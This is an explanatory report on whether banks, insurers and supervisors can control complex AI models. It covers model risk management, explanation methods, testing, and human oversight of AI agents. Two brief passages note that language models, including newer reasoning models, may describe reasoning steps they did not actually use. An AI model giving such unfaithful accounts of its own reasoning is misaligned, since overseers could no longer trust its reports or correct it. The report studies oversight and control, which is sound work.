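# Complex AI in financial services: whether managers and supervisors can control it

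## Who is meant to control AI in a financial firm

Banks, insurers and investment firms use artificial intelligence (AI) to score loan applicants, detect fraud, price insurance, trade securities and answer customers. The software ranges from statistical formulas that would fit on a page to systems that draft documents or carry out whole tasks on their own. A faulty model can lose a firm money or lead it to treat thousands of customers wrongly before anyone notices. Firms therefore employ people to test and question their models and switch them off if necessary. Public authorities, called supervisors, check that firms do this. Most of these arrangements date from when the typical model was fairly simple, and people disagree about whether staff and supervisors can still control the models that firms now use.

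Consumer lending shows the arrangements at work. The European Union's AI Act treats credit underwriting as high-risk (Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues, *Regulating AI in the financial sector*, 2024). The Financial Stability Board (FSB) is an international body that coordinates national financial authorities. An annex to its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) sketches a bank that wants to replace its old lending formula with a machine-learning model, which derives its rules from past data. The model does somewhat better than the formula in early tests. But it uses hundreds of facts about each applicant, which interact in complicated ways, and the staff do not know how it weighs them.

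### Four kinds of model

The old formula is probably a linear scorecard, which adds up points. In the usual version the total stands for the logarithm of the odds that the applicant will repay:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of repayment, each x is a fact about the applicant and each b is the fixed weight on that fact. If a missed payment lowers the score by 40 points, it does so for every applicant, and a loan officer can see the reason for a refusal on the score sheet.

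A decision tree sorts applicants by yes-or-no questions (is income above this level? has the applicant missed a payment?) and assigns a number to each resulting group. Gradient boosting builds small trees one after another, often hundreds of them, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their results. The same missed payment can therefore count heavily against one applicant and hardly at all against another, depending on income, the age of the account and the other questions in the trees. Anyone with access to the model file can inspect every rule in it, but nobody can hold the whole sum in mind. According to the FSB, several banks already use models of this type, or neural networks, to approve or decline credit card and car loan requests.

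A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as a large language model, usually trained by an outside company on vast amounts of text or images. In lending, it tends to help prepare decisions rather than make them. One commercial bank in the FSB's case studies built an assistant that extracts figures from small firms' financial documents and drafts the credit proposal, which cut the time for a first draft from more than a day to 15 minutes. The assistant extracted the figures with a little over 80% accuracy, so the person approving the loan still has many errors to catch. Testing is also difficult because a small change in the wording of a request can change the answer, and there is often no single right answer to compare it with.

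Agentic AI plans and carries out several steps towards a goal with limited human involvement. A lending agent might ask the applicant for a missing payslip, query a credit bureau, run the scoring model and send the offer. The FSB warns that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and go wrong at any of them, so a check on the final loan offer may miss an earlier error.

### From the developer to the examiner

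Many of the job descriptions in this chain go back to *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers know as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, issued it that April with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The guidance defines model risk as the potential for harm from decisions based on incorrect or misused model outputs. A loan model with no errors can still cause harm through misuse, for example if a bank built it using data on salaried workers and then applies it to the self-employed.

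The developer chooses the data, the inputs and the method. This takes statistics and some knowledge of lending, for instance to judge whether past borrowers resemble the people now applying and how the model behaves at extremes of income or debt. The Federal Reserve and OCC also ask for documentation that would let someone unfamiliar with the model understand how it operates, what it assumes and where it stops working. A few pages are enough for a scorecard, but it is not obvious that any document could explain a model with hundreds of interacting inputs this well.

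An independent validator then looks for what the developer missed. Validators should have no stake in whether the model passes, and they need technical skill and familiarity with the business that will use it. The Federal Reserve and OCC called the aim "effective challenge", meaning criticism from objective, informed people who can get the model changed. It depends on incentives, competence and influence together, so a skilled validator is not enough if the lending division ignores the findings.

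Suppose the bank lets the model settle clear cases and sends borderline ones to a loan officer. The officer is the reviewer and can override the model, replacing its recommendation with a human decision. To do this, the officer needs to know which applicants the model judges badly and which facts it lacks, more than the mathematics behind it. The officer also needs time and a reason to disagree. The FSB says human oversight is meaningful only if people have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC were already wary of relying on users to criticise models, because people seldom question an outcome that favours them. For example, a lending team whose bonus depends on volume has little reason to question a model that approves loans generously.

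The model's owner in the business, here the senior manager who runs consumer lending, is responsible for the model as a whole. Senior management also writes the policies, appoints competent staff, and reads and acts on the findings of validators and auditors. To do this, a manager must be able to tell a serious finding from a routine one, but does not need to be able to rebuild the model.

The board is ultimately accountable. Directors decide how much model risk the bank will accept, and the FSB suggests that they might forbid some uses, such as fully automated decisions in critical business areas. They are particularly concerned with the combined risk of all the bank's models. If the loan model and the model that calculates how much capital to set aside against bad loans both use the same faulty data, they will fail at the same time, and neither model's manager is well placed to foresee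 this.

Internal auditors check that the validation took place on time and that the validators were free to report bad news. They do not repeat the validation, but they need enough modelling knowledge to recognise a superficial test.

The last person involved is the examiner, who works for the supervisor and inspects the bank from outside. The authorities meant their guidance for examiners as well as banks, according to the cover note in the San Francisco Fed's *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The examiner judges whether the people inside the bank have the loan model under control, largely from records those people keep, but does not approve the model. The examiner then does the same at another bank with a different model.

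### Model risk management, step by step

The bank coordinates these people's work through model risk management, which starts with an inventory. The bank enters the loan model in a firm-wide list with its purpose, inputs and outputs, any limits on its use, the names of the people responsible, the dates of past and planned tests, and how long the bank expects the model to remain valid.

Next, the validator examines whether the model's design makes sense and compares it with alternatives. Sensitivity tests show whether a small change in an input, such as income, makes the score jump. The validator then compares the model's predictions with what borrowers did during a period the developer had not used. If the model predicted that 4% of a group would default and 9% did, someone has to find out whether the cause is chance, a missing factor or a wrong assumption. Loans take years to go bad, so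 the Federal Reserve and OCC recommend early-warning measures in the meantime.

If validators find significant deficiencies in a model, the bank should keep it out of use or allow it only under tight constraints, and should reject it if the bank cannot fix them. Risk-control staff need the authority to restrict a model even when business units want to use it.

Once the model is live, staff monitor it by comparing its scores with outside benchmarks, such as credit bureau data, and studying the loan officers' overrides. Frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improve the results, are a sign that the model needs rebuilding. Each model is reviewed at least once a year, and internal audit checks whether all of this was done. British supervisors have since set out five broadly similar principles.

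An annual review makes sense if the model running in December is still the one validated in January. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, argue that the 2011 regime assumes this stability, largely without stating it, and that systems which keep retraining in production break the assumption. This is a fair reading, if slightly harsh, since the regime did call for continuing monitoring and for new validation after any material change. But it was designed for changes that came from the market or from decisions by the bank's own staff, who would log each alteration to the code. A boosted-tree loan model that the bank trains once and then freezes fits that design as well as a scorecard does.

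Foundation models fit it less well, because the vendor may change the underlying model without adequate notice. Agents fit it even less well. The FSB warns in its final report of October 2026 that what agents do, and can do, may change over time, especially when they gain new tools or receive new prompts (quoted by the trade news site PYMNTS in *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation*, 2026). The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced SR 11-7 in April, excludes generative and agentic AI.

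### Complexity, opacity and consequence

Complexity, opacity and danger are different properties, though arguments about AI in finance often treat them as one. A model's complexity depends on how many parts, interactions and changing dependencies it has. A model is opaque when people cannot follow its workings, whatever the reason. If a vendor sold a bank a ten-line scorecard and kept the weights secret, the model would be very simple but opaque to the bank. A system of twenty plain formulas that feed into one another is complicated, but with good documentation a patient person can trace it from end to end.

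Disclosure can only reduce opacity that comes from secrecy. The FSB distinguishes transparency, how much information people receive about a model, from explainability, how far a human can understand how the model turns inputs into outputs. A vendor could disclose everything it knows about a foundation model and still be unable to explain a particular answer.

Consequence, the harm that an error could do, is separate again. Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, a paper on safety-critical engineering that borrows from banking, write model risk as an expected cost. For a model with a limited set of outputs it comes to:

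R = Σₛ Σₒ P(s) · P(o | s) · I(s, o)

For a loan, s is the truth about the applicant (would repay, would not), o is the model's output (approve, decline), and I is the cost of that combination. P(s) is how common each sort of applicant is, and P(o | s) is how often the model gives that output for that sort of applicant. The formula has no term for complexity. If an elaborate neural network misdirects 5% of 10,000 letters at a cost of £2 each, the expected loss is £1,000. If a ten-line scorecard wrongly approves 1% of 10,000 loans at a cost of £5,000 each, the expected loss is £500,000. Di Francesco and colleagues observe that a model whose output nobody uses carries no risk beyond the money spent on building it.

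Complexity can still cause harm. The formula depends on estimated error rates, and the less people understand a model, the less sure they can be that last year's error rate will hold for next year's applicants. The potential harm also does not depend only on how important the task is. The FSB gives the example of an agent that has a trivial job but can access a lot of sensitive data.

### Knowing the model, knowing its risks, being able to stop it

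Whether managers and supervisors are competent to control complex AI depends on three abilities, and a person can have any one of them without the others.

Understanding how a model gets from inputs to outputs is different from knowing its risks, meaning where it is likely to fail, whom the failure would hurt and which rules it would break. At the FSB's hypothetical lender, the developers know the model best. The consumer compliance experts could not have built it, but they notice that some inputs, innocent in themselves, are correlated with characteristics that the law forbids lenders to use, and the bank drops those inputs. In a study of US mortgages summarised by Aldridge and Krawciw, Fuster and colleagues found that moving from a traditional underwriting model to machine learning widened the gaps in credit outcomes between and within racial and ethnic groups. The main cause was the model's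 greater flexibility, which a developer would normally count as a strength.

A loan officer can reverse one decision but cannot withdraw the model, and the senior manager who can withdraw it may not know when to. The bank also needs another way to assess loans, because applicants will still be waiting after the model is switched off. The FSB's lender keeps its old model running next to the new one, chiefly to compare their results, but this also gives it something to fall back on. A bank that has dismantled its scorecard and moved its underwriters to other work would find it very hard to switch its model off.

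Timing matters as well with agents, because a loan officer can hold back a letter of refusal, but there may be no way to undo an agent's transfer of money or customer data. The FSB's final guidance therefore asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, a Reuters report carried by CNA. Setting those triggers requires knowing in advance which steps could do serious harm, and the people who answer the requests have to be able to tell good ones from bad ones.

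## Why complexity should make control harder, and the case against

The worry about complex AI in finance rests on a short argument that people seldom write out in full:

1. To control a model, someone has to notice when it goes wrong, early enough to act.
2. People notice errors by following how the model reached an output, or by comparing its outputs with what later proved right.
3. Complexity makes a model's workings harder to follow and its results more expensive to check.
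4. So a firm that adopts a more complex model, and keeps the same staff and budget, will miss more errors.

The dispute is over how much harder complexity makes it to check a model, and whether complexity matters much compared with the power a firm gives the model.

### Interactions nobody can trace

Suppose a bank uses a scorecard with 12 inputs. It contains 13 numbers, a weight for each input and a starting constant, and a loan officer can read them in a minute. The bank then replaces it with 500 boosted trees, each up to six yes-or-no questions deep. Each tree can sort applicants into up to 2⁶ = 64 final groups, or leaves, so the model has up to 32,000 leaves, each with its own number. A validator who spent ten seconds on each leaf would need up to 89 hours to read the model once.

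Reading it would not help much anyway, because the inputs act together. One path through a tree can combine six inputs, and 12 inputs form 2,509 different groups of six or fewer. A single applicant's score is the sum of 500 leaf values, reached through up to 3,000 questions. A clerk could redo the sum by hand and confirm the score, but still could not briefly explain to an applicant why the bank had refused the loan.

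*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that people can understand only about seven rules or nodes. The paper is from the Financial Stability Institute, a unit of the Bank for International Settlements that supports supervisors around the world. If the estimate is even roughly right, a validator can't follow the whole of even one tree of this depth, which has up to 63 questions.

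The argument also holds only if the interactions matter. A boosted model can contain thousands of them, but only a handful may change any decision. A validator can check by fitting a plain scorecard to the complex model's scores and measuring the error. If the error is very small, the scorecard's 13 numbers describe the model well, and the bank may not need the trees.

Neural networks do not have readable rules. A large language model has billions of parameters and picks each next word partly by a random draw, so the same request can produce different answers. Researchers have begun to trace the steps between prompt and answer, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite such work on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the tracing is partial and covers one prompt at a time.

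### Explanations that only approximate the model

When nobody can follow a model from the inside, a firm can probe it from outside and build a summary of how it behaves. A common tool for this is SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, which divides a model's output among its inputs. The idea comes from cooperative game theory, as *Explaining AI in Finance* notes, where the problem is how to share a payoff that several players earned together. A player's Shapley value is the average amount by which the payoff changes when that player joins, taken over every order in which the players could arrive. For input i among n inputs:

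φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S is a group of inputs other than i, and v(S) is the model's average output when only the inputs in S are known. The sum runs over every such group, including the empty one. The fraction weights each group by how often its members, and no others, would come before i if the inputs were put in random order.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model uses two inputs and the average applicant scores 60. This applicant would score 70 if only their income were known, 40 if only their missed payment were known, and 45 if both were known. Income adds 10 points if it is considered first and 5 if second, so its Shapley value is the average, 7.5. The missed payment lowers the score by 20 points if considered first and 25 if second, so its value is −22.5. The two values add up to −15, the gap between this applicant's score and the average.

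That calculation took four scores, because each of the two inputs could be included or left out. With 20 inputs it takes 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, and with 300 inputs the count has 91 digits. Software avoids scoring every combination by sampling them or, for tree models, by a shortcut that uses the trees' structure. A bank can therefore get exact values for boosted trees, but usually only estimates for a neural network.

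Even the exact values depend on how the software fills in missing inputs. To score an applicant "with only the income known", it has to supply the other inputs, often by borrowing them from other applicants. It may then score someone with a surgeon's salary and a school-leaver's job history, a combination that did not appear in the model's training data. The FSB names correlated inputs as a weakness of these tools for this sort of reason.

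LIME, another common method, makes slightly altered copies of one applicant's data, runs the model on each, and fits a simple model to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. This produces a small scorecard that applies only to applicants similar to that one, and its quality depends partly on how much the copies are altered.

A counterfactual explanation leaves out the weights and gives the smallest change that would have altered the decision. In one example that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. A customer can understand this and perhaps act on it. But the same refusal usually has several counterfactuals (earn more, owe less, wait until the account is older), and the lender picks which one to send. A counterfactual is also less useful to the validator than to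 the customer, because it concerns one decision and reveals little about how the model behaves overall.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list the known failures of explanation methods. SHAP and LIME can misstate what the model did. A small change in an applicant's data can produce a drastically different explanation, and an explanation that holds for one set of customers may not hold for a wider one. There is also no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct. This last failure seems the most serious for control. A validator can eventually check predictions of default against what happened, but no later event shows that income really was the reason for a refusal. If SHAP and LIME disagree, the validator therefore has no way to tell which is right. The FSB advises firms to combine several methods, which will expose disagreements but not resolve them.

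Accurate explanations can also differ because equally accurate models differ. Suppose that among a bank's past borrowers, income and credit limit always rose and fell together. A model that uses only income and a model that uses only credit limit could then make identical predictions for those borrowers, and so be equally accurate. SHAP would attribute a refusal to income under the first model and to credit limit under the second. A bank that retrained its model every month might give the same customer a new reason each time for the same decision. Real credit files are messier, but many of their inputs do move together.

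A language model will explain its output if asked, but the explanation may be misleading. In one of the FSB's hypothetical cases, an insurer has its claims assistant set out the steps behind each output, knowing that the model may have used different ones. The insurer lets only some of its claims staff use the assistant, and nothing the assistant writes goes straight to a customer. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues say that the newer "reasoning" models may also describe steps they didn't use.

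All this weakens control only if reviewers and validators would otherwise use explanations to catch errors. Experiments are needed to show whether they do.

### Testing that grows with the number of segments

A validator who cannot follow a model can still test it, and the number of cases needed is easy to calculate. If the model's true error rate were 1%, the chance of n correct results in a row would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. About 300 error-free cases therefore support, with 95% confidence, the claim that the error rate is under 1%. A single error raises the requirement to 473 cases. Even a model with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would complete 300 cases without an error only 22% of the time.

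The bank may also want that assurance for each kind of customer. Five age bands, four regions and five types of employment make 100 segments, which together need about 30,000 error-free cases. Adding one yes-or-no characteristic doubles the number of cases needed.

Complexity limits what a validator can assume. A scorecard applies the same weights to everyone, so a validator can learn something about how it works for the self-employed by testing it on salaried workers. A boosted model can treat the two groups differently, so the validator would first have to show that it behaves alike for both, which is the question the test was meant to answer. The bank can't simply remove this flexibility, because it is what makes the model more accurate.

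A large card issuer has millions of past accounts and can test a model on 30,000 of them in a morning. Testing takes much more work when a person has to judge each answer, as with a language model that drafts credit proposals. At five minutes each, 30,000 drafts take 2,500 hours, more than one employee works in a year. Where cases are scarce, as with defaults by very large companies, the bank could not collect 300 per segment.

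### Models that change, and models the firm cannot open

Validation results apply only to the version tested. When a bank refits a scorecard each month, the validator can compare its 13 numbers with last month's and see what changed. Comparing two sets of 32,000 leaves line by line is not informative, so each new version of the complex model has to be tested again. If a full round of testing takes six weeks and the bank retrains the model every four, the validators will always be reporting on a model the bank has already replaced.

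Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also note that many rules require a firm to follow a set process when it changes a model, but nobody has settled what counts as a change when a model updates itself as data arrive. Every update might count, or only those that shift results by a certain amount, in which case someone has to measure the shift.

Much of the change comes from outside the firm. Aldridge and Krawciw imagine a hedge fund whose trading signal depends on a licensed model that turns news text into numbers. The vendor upgrades the model and the fund's pattern of returns shifts, but no alarm goes off because the data feed, the vendor's model and the fund's portfolio software are all working as designed. A fund that built the whole pipeline itself would at least know when the model changed.

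Supervisors disagree about how well a firm must understand a third-party model. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the US guidance of 2011 let banks rely more on sensitivity tests and comparison with other models, and Japan's supervisor accepts validation based on the best available information. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is stricter and considers a third-party model unfit for purpose if the firm does not fully understand it. Read literally, that would bar its banks from using nearly every commercial language model, since the vendors do not fully understand them either.

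### More output than people can check

One large insurer in the FSB's case studies receives about 4,000 requests a month for a preliminary view on a client. An AI system now drafts each one in about 45 seconds, while staff used to take one to three working days. If an underwriter spent ten minutes checking each draft, the checks would take 667 hours a month, or the time of about four people. The firm could keep those people or shorten the checks, and shorter checks would increase the savings that justified the project. Most of this would also be true of a simple system, but a complex one makes each check slower because the underwriter has less idea where to look.

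Human oversight becomes harder as firms use more AI agents. The FSB considers it impractical for people to monitor the agents' decisions in real time at that scale, and suggests that another AI system may have to help. This would leave people with fewer decisions to monitor, but validators would have a second model to check.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, give the most formal version of the argument. Both work in the Federal Reserve system and write in a personal capacity. They start from the way banks calculate expected loan losses and write the expected harm from an agent as:

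expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

The blast radius is how much the action can reach. They then prove that when harm is irreversible, no amount of detection or ability to undo can replace prevention, such as withholding the dangerous power from the agent. The proof depends mostly on the assumption that review cannot intercept an irreversible action. If a person approves every payment before it leaves the bank, review does intercept it and the theorem does not apply. The theorem does apply to an agent that acts before anyone looks, but it applies equally to a crude script that sends payments in milliseconds, so the result depends on speed and power and hardly on complexity.

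### What reaches the supervisor

The examiner faces all of these problems too, and works largely from the firm's own records. If the developers do not know why the model refuses certain applicants, they cannot document the reason. The file may still look thorough, because SHAP charts look the same whether or not they are faithful to the model. A firm that admits it understands its model poorly may make a worse impression than one that does not realise it has the problem.

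Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report the Swiss supervisor's view that nobody can critically assess results that cannot be understood, explained or reproduced. They also cite the International Association of Insurance Supervisors' concern that an insurer could underprice risks for some time without anyone noticing. They point out that complexity is one factor that raises a model's risk rating, and a higher rating brings stricter requirements, so the rules demand the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain.

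The examiner could in principle test the model directly instead of relying on the firm's account of it, but may lack the access, data or skills to do so.

### Consequence, testing and the opacity of people

Opponents of this argument say that complexity is the wrong property to focus on. In November 2026 the regulator of US national banks told its examiners that a system's risk class may depend on its potential consequences, how much agency it has and how closely people oversee it, rather than on its technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write internal drafts.

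Rating models by consequence is a sound way to decide where to look first, but it helps less in choosing between two models that would do the same job. A scorecard and a neural network that approve the same loans have the same power over the same customers. They differ in how likely they are to go wrong and how soon anyone would know, and complexity affects those odds. The disagreement is about whether examiners can leave complexity out of the rating without missing much.

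A more direct objection is that a firm can test a model's outcomes without understanding how it works internally. The FSB's hypothetical lender could not fully assess whether its new model made sense, so it demanded better performance from the model and monitored it more closely. Aldridge and Krawciw propose an alarm that needs no access to the model's internals. It tracks the covariance between a system's decisions and their costs, which measures how much the two move together. They show that this covariance, which a firm can calculate from its own records, is never smaller than the system's regret, the loss that comes from deciding without full knowledge of the costs. A rise above the level at validation serves as a warning. So far they have demonstrated the alarm only on synthetic data.

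Testing outcomes works well when they arrive quickly and cover the cases that matter, but in lending they do neither. Loans can take years to fail, and the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so tests cannot detect wrongful refusals. Past outcomes also cannot show that a pattern is about to break. A model trained while lenders were granting payment holidays, when few borrowers on any income recorded a missed payment, might score well in every test until the holidays ended. Someone who could see how heavily it relied on clean payment records would have had a reason to object beforehand.

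Human judgement is opaque too. A loan officer cannot say exactly how much each factor counted towards a refusal, and the reasons the officer gives afterwards may not be the real ones. A bank can run the same application through a frozen scoring model a thousand times with one detail altered, which would be impractical with an officer. In this respect, even a very complex model is easier to examine than the person it replaces. But 200 loan officers make different mistakes, which partly cancel out, while a single model repeats its mistakes across applicants. Nagaraj and Lee find the same problem across systems that share a foundation model. Adding more agents, within a firm or across the industry, does not reduce the risk from that shared model below a certain level.

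The last objection is that the simpler model may be worse. An easily understood fraud model still costs customers money if it misses more fraud, and the FSB accepts that better prediction may justify a less explainable model in some fraud detection. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that Dutch authorities have pointed to a rule requiring banks' capital models to give plausible and intuitive results, even though an AI model's unintuitive estimate can turn out to be more accurate. A firm that makes this case has to prove it for the model in question. An international bank in the FSB's case studies expected a machine-learning model to beat its existing trading model, but tests showed that it did not do so consistently, and the training data did not represent the conditions the model would meet in use. The bank postponed the project and kept the old model.

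### Haldane and Madouros on simple rules

The claim so far has been that complexity makes errors harder to catch. Haldane and Madouros (2012) went further in *The dog and the frisbee*, a Bank of England speech on bank regulation, and argued that complexity also produces more errors. The first Basel Accord, the 1988 international agreement on how much capital banks must hold, ran to 30 pages and used five risk weights. The third, written after the financial crisis, ran to 616 pages. By then large banks were setting their own capital requirements with models that could contain several million parameters, estimated from at most 20 or 30 years of credit data.

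Haldane and Madouros tested whether the sophistication had helped by comparing two pre-crisis measures of safety at about 100 banks with assets over $100 billion. In the crisis, 37 of these banks failed or needed government rescue. The risk-weighted ratio divides a bank's capital by its assets, counting riskier assets more heavily, while the leverage ratio counts all assets equally. Failed banks had leverage ratios 1.2 percentage points lower on average than survivors, a statistically significant difference, but their risk-weighted ratios did not differ significantly.

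The explanation they offered is overfitting, in which a model mistakes accidents in its data for lasting patterns. Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2021), in *Taking uncertainty seriously*, a follow-up from some of the same researchers, set out the logic with a standard decomposition:

prediction error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far a model's average estimate lies from the truth, and variance is how much the estimate would change if the model had learned from a different sample. A simple rule ignores information, so it tends to have more bias, but it has few parameters to get wrong. A flexible model has less bias but, with little data, a lot of variance. Haldane and Madouros showed the effect with artificial asset prices generated from a known formula. With less than about two years of daily data, a simpler formula predicted better than the true one. The true formula needed more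 than 100,000 days of data, or about 400 years, to predict better than the simpler one.

The bank evidence is more mixed than the speech's title suggests. Among 8,500 mostly small US banks, Haldane and Madouros found that the ranking reversed and the risk-weighted ratio was the one that predicted failure. Yang (2016), in *Predicting bank failures*, studied 417 failures between 2008 and 2012 and similarly found that the leverage ratio was better for large banks and both ratios were informative for smaller ones. Jackson (2024) wrote in *Regulation Fallacies and misconceptions* that major banks did not start using internal credit models under the second Basel Accord until 2008. If so, the risk-weighted ratios that did badly before the crisis rested largely on the coarse weights of 1988, and their poor performance is weak evidence against complex models. In the discussion after the speech, one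 participant offered a simpler explanation, blaming 15 years of lax regulation (Kansas City Fed, 2012).

Aikman and colleagues reach a more modest conclusion than the speech. They find that simple methods can sometimes outperform complex ones, especially when data are short or extreme losses are common, and that simple methods work best alongside complex ones. The argument therefore applies to some models more than others. A card issuer with millions of accounts has enough data for a flexible model, and its validators can test for overfitting. A bank modelling the worst loss in a generation faces conditions close to those in which simple rules did better. Most lending AI resembles the card issuer's model in ordinary times but moves closer to the bank's in a crisis, when past borrowers become a poor guide to present ones.

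### The Financial Stability Institute's bargain

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues look for conditions under which supervisors could accept models that nobody fully understands. Existing rules, if applied strictly, could keep such models out of use. According to a commentary by CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law, the rules in effect prohibit the most advanced ones. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think such a ban could deprive banks and insurers of useful tools for managing risk.

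They first propose that firms set explainability standards according to what each model does, and use several explanation methods where one is not enough. A developer who wants to use a complex model would have to justify it by showing how much it improves on a simpler one across a variety of scenarios. The more consequential proposal is a waiver, under which a supervisor could allow a model that falls short of the explainability standard if its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better" than that of simpler models, the shortfall is limited, and the use is not too risky.

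In exchange, the firm would often test whether the model gives stable and repeatable results, perhaps with outside testers, and would monitor its outputs continuously. It might also need tighter control of data and closer human oversight. Automatic circuit breakers would halt the model in extreme conditions, and where the stakes are high the firm would have to be ready to stop using it quickly. The paper proposes stricter limits for models that help set a bank's own capital requirement. Supervisors might allow them only for certain kinds of exposure, or set a higher floor for the results, so that a model could not cut required capital by much however well it seemed to perform.

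The waiver has two weaknesses. There is no accepted way to measure whether an explanation is correct, so it is unclear how a supervisor would establish that a gap in explainability is "limited". The safeguards also depend on testing, monitoring and human oversight, which complexity weakens according to the argument at the start of this section. If that argument is right, the waiver relies most on these controls where they work worst. If its opponents are right that outcomes are enough, the waiver is stricter than necessary and could be simpler. The paper does not try to show that the safeguards work, and it adds that supervisors' staff will need more training to judge what firms submit.

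### What each side predicts

If complexity itself weakens control, people in experiments should catch fewer errors from a complex model than from a simple one of equal accuracy, and faithful explanations should narrow the gap. Staff overrides in bank records should improve decisions less often when the model is complex, and firms should take longer to discover its faults. Accounts of past failures should describe staff who had the authority to step in but did not know anything was wrong. Inspectors should find the weakest validation at firms that use neural networks and rented foundation models, and teaching managers and examiners how models work should make them noticeably better at their jobs.

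If consequence and autonomy matter more than complexity, the worst losses should come from systems with a lot of power and few limits, many of them technically crude. Investigators should often find that someone saw the problem but lacked the authority or incentive to stop it. Explanations should do little to help people catch errors, while hard limits, good outcome tests and a working off switch should help a lot. Training in modelling should improve control less than changing who has the authority to say no.

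The evidence can mislead in two ways. Most models in use are simple, so most failures will involve simple models even if complex ones fail at a higher rate. A list of failures is not very informative without a count of the models that didn't fail. Large, well-staffed firms also tend to adopt complex models first. If those firms report few incidents, their staff may be the reason, and a smaller lender that buys the same model may not get the same result.

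## Experiments on whether people catch an AI system's errors

A bank's records make it hard to tell a good reviewer from a lucky one, because nobody knows which of the model's outputs were wrong at the time. In an experiment, the researcher knows the right answers, gives the AI's advice to a random subset of participants, and counts both over-reliance, which is accepting an AI output that a careful check would have rejected, and under-reliance, which is rejecting a sound one.

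Suppose the AI is wrong in a share e of cases. The reviewer catches a share c of the wrong outputs and spoils a share s of the right ones. The error rate of the two together is:

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)s

If a loan model is wrong 5% of the time and an officer catches 60% of its errors, 2% of decisions are still wrong. If the officer also overturns one in 20 correct decisions, that adds 4.75 percentage points, for a total error rate of 6.75%, higher than the 5% without a reviewer. Review also helps less as the model improves, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct decisions to overturn.

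### Loan officers and bankers

In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from banking and half from human resources. They first had 528 members of the public play a lending game, in which each player borrowed 100 tokens, which became 300, and chose how many to return. They used the results to train a "generic" model that used gender and nationality to predict who would repay well, and a "fair" one that used neither. A parallel hiring task used an arithmetic test.

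Each professional then made 12 choices between two applicants, and the bankers' pay depended on what one of their chosen applicants had repaid. A third of the participants saw no grades, a third saw the fair model's grades and a third saw the generic model's, with LIME weights to explain them. The researchers told the last group that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals hardly followed either model. When the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they picked that applicant about 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. The biased advice still influenced their choices. Professionals working without AI favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair model, and with the generic model, which favoured men and Germans, they discriminated against women and Italians.

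A conference paper on the experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, calls this algorithm aversion, a tendency to disregard a machine's advice. The term describes the average choice well, but it should not reassure a bank much, because staff may ignore most of a model's good advice and still absorb some of its bias, even after a warning.

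The experiment is a weaker test of whether people notice mistakes. The generic lending model was more accurate than the other model (92% against 85%), so the bankers had a financial reason to use it despite its bias. Both accuracy figures are probably too high, because the team had no separate test data. In interviews afterwards, 13 of the participants tended to put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the model.

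Some of the reluctance may come from how the advice is displayed. In *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025), 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors judged simplified versions of real applications, with a bonus of $0.10 for each right answer. One group had no AI, one saw the model's risk score as a probability, and three saw only whether the score was above a threshold (30%, 50% or 70%, depending on the group). The group with the 50% threshold was 4 percentage points more accurate than the group with the full score and 6 points more accurate than the group with no AI. It also decided about 7% faster than the full-score group.

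Showing loan officers less information can improve their decisions. Suppose the model gives an applicant a 55% chance of repaying, but the officer dislikes something in the file and refuses. If the screen shows only "above 50%", the score could be anywhere from 50% to 100%. With scores spread evenly, the average is about 75%, and the officer approves. In this experiment approving was the better choice, because the file contained nothing useful that the score didn't already reflect.

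The result concerns people who use a good model badly, because the experiment included no faulty model for them to catch. If a model were faulty, a score of 51% might prompt an officer to look again, but the threshold hides that score.

Reviewers help more when they have information the model lacks. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, ran a field experiment with 428 firms that sell goods to other businesses on credit. All of them used scores and recommended credit limits from one company, whose neural network predicted late payment. Half of the firms, chosen at random, got a slider to adjust the recommended limit. They used it, and over the following months their customers' payments and credit scores improved more than those of the other firms' customers.

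The improvement came entirely from customers with little public information, namely private companies with no published accounts or social media. The slider made no detectable difference for other customers. Where several suppliers were competing for the same customer, it worsened credit risk but also brought in more orders later, so some overrides were probably made to win sales. The experiment was short, and Costello sat on the advisory board of the company that ran the platform.

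*Rise of the Machines* reports a randomised comparison of an algorithm with human underwriters in car lending. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% fewer defaults. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the humans did worse on risky and complicated ones, which a bank would normally pass to a person. The gap was wider where an underwriter's interests were likely to conflict with the lender's.

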